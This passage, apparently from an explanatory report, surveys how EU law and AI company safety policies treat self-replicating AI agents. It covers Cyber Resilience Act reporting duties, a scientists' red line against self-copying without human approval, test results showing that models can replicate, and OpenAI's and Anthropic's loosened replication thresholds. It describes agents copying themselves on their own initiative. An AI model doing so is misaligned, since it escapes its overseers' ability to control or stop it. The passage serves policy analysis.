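The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, covers hardware and software sold in Europe. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027, but its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The reporting rules also cover products already on the market.

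These duties fall on manufacturers, not on the people who find flaws. A worm that exploits a product inside a laboratory doesn't start the 24-hour period, because the law applies to malicious use without the owner's consent. If criminals later use the published worm against the same product, the period starts as soon as the manufacturer finds out. Those 24 hours are much easier for the manufacturer if the worm's author has already notified it privately under one of the voluntary disclosure deadlines.

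The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover open-source software unless somebody supplies it as part of a business, so a hobbyist who posts a self-copying agent has no duties under it. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use will have lighter duties from December 2027. Neither of the two EU laws requires anyone to report that an agent has begun copying itself in the wild, unless the event also involves an exploited product or one of the most powerful models.

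### Red lines and company safety policies

Scientists have proposed stricter limits than any legislature has adopted. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Beijing signed by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, among others. One of its proposed red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval or assistance". The rule would also cover creating new systems of similar ability, so it would apply to an agent that installed a different model on the next machine.

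The statement has no legal force, but it sets a demanding standard because it prohibits the ability to replicate as well as the act. Palisade's results suggest that several public models already have some of that ability, at least against easy targets. A rule that covered only the act would be simpler to enforce. It would allow Alice to ask her agent to make one copy on a server she pays for, but prohibit an Automaton agent from starting a child on its own initiative.

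Air and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced the role of self-replication in their safety policies. These policies specify which abilities in a new model require stronger safeguards before the company releases it or continues developing it.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked replication as part of its model autonomy category. The second version, published in April 2025, instead lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category. OpenAI says it tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Research categories cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all these criteria. Air and colleagues conclude that replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

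That is true of replication by itself, but OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity as a category, so a model that could spread by breaking into well-defended networks would need strong safeguards. The change matters more for agents that spread by renting servers, since they need no hacking skill. OpenAI's argument that replication can't be measured is also weaker now that several teams have measured it, though they measured whether copies run and not how much damage a population of them would do.

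Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply ASL-3, a stricter set of security and misuse protections. In October 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" instead. A model that could replicate autonomously would get further testing while the company prepared stronger safeguards, but it would no longer trigger those safeguards automatically. Air and colleagues say that version 3.0 of the policy, from 2026, drops replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

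There is a reasonable case for both changes. Copying a program to another server isn't very harmful in itself, and ordinary software does it routinely. The damage depends on what the copies can do and whether anyone can stop them, so a company may learn more by testing hacking ability and resistance to oversight directly. The timing is a concern, though, because a threshold is most useful when models are about to cross it, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's tests, came out in the same month as version 3.0.

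These policies cover only the models that each company develops, so they don't bind an outsider who writes a self-copying agent. To use either company's hosted models, the outsider must accept a usage policy that prohibits malware, and the company can close the account. If the agent is built around a downloaded model instead, its author has no such agreement with anyone, and the only private rules left are those of the site where the code is posted.
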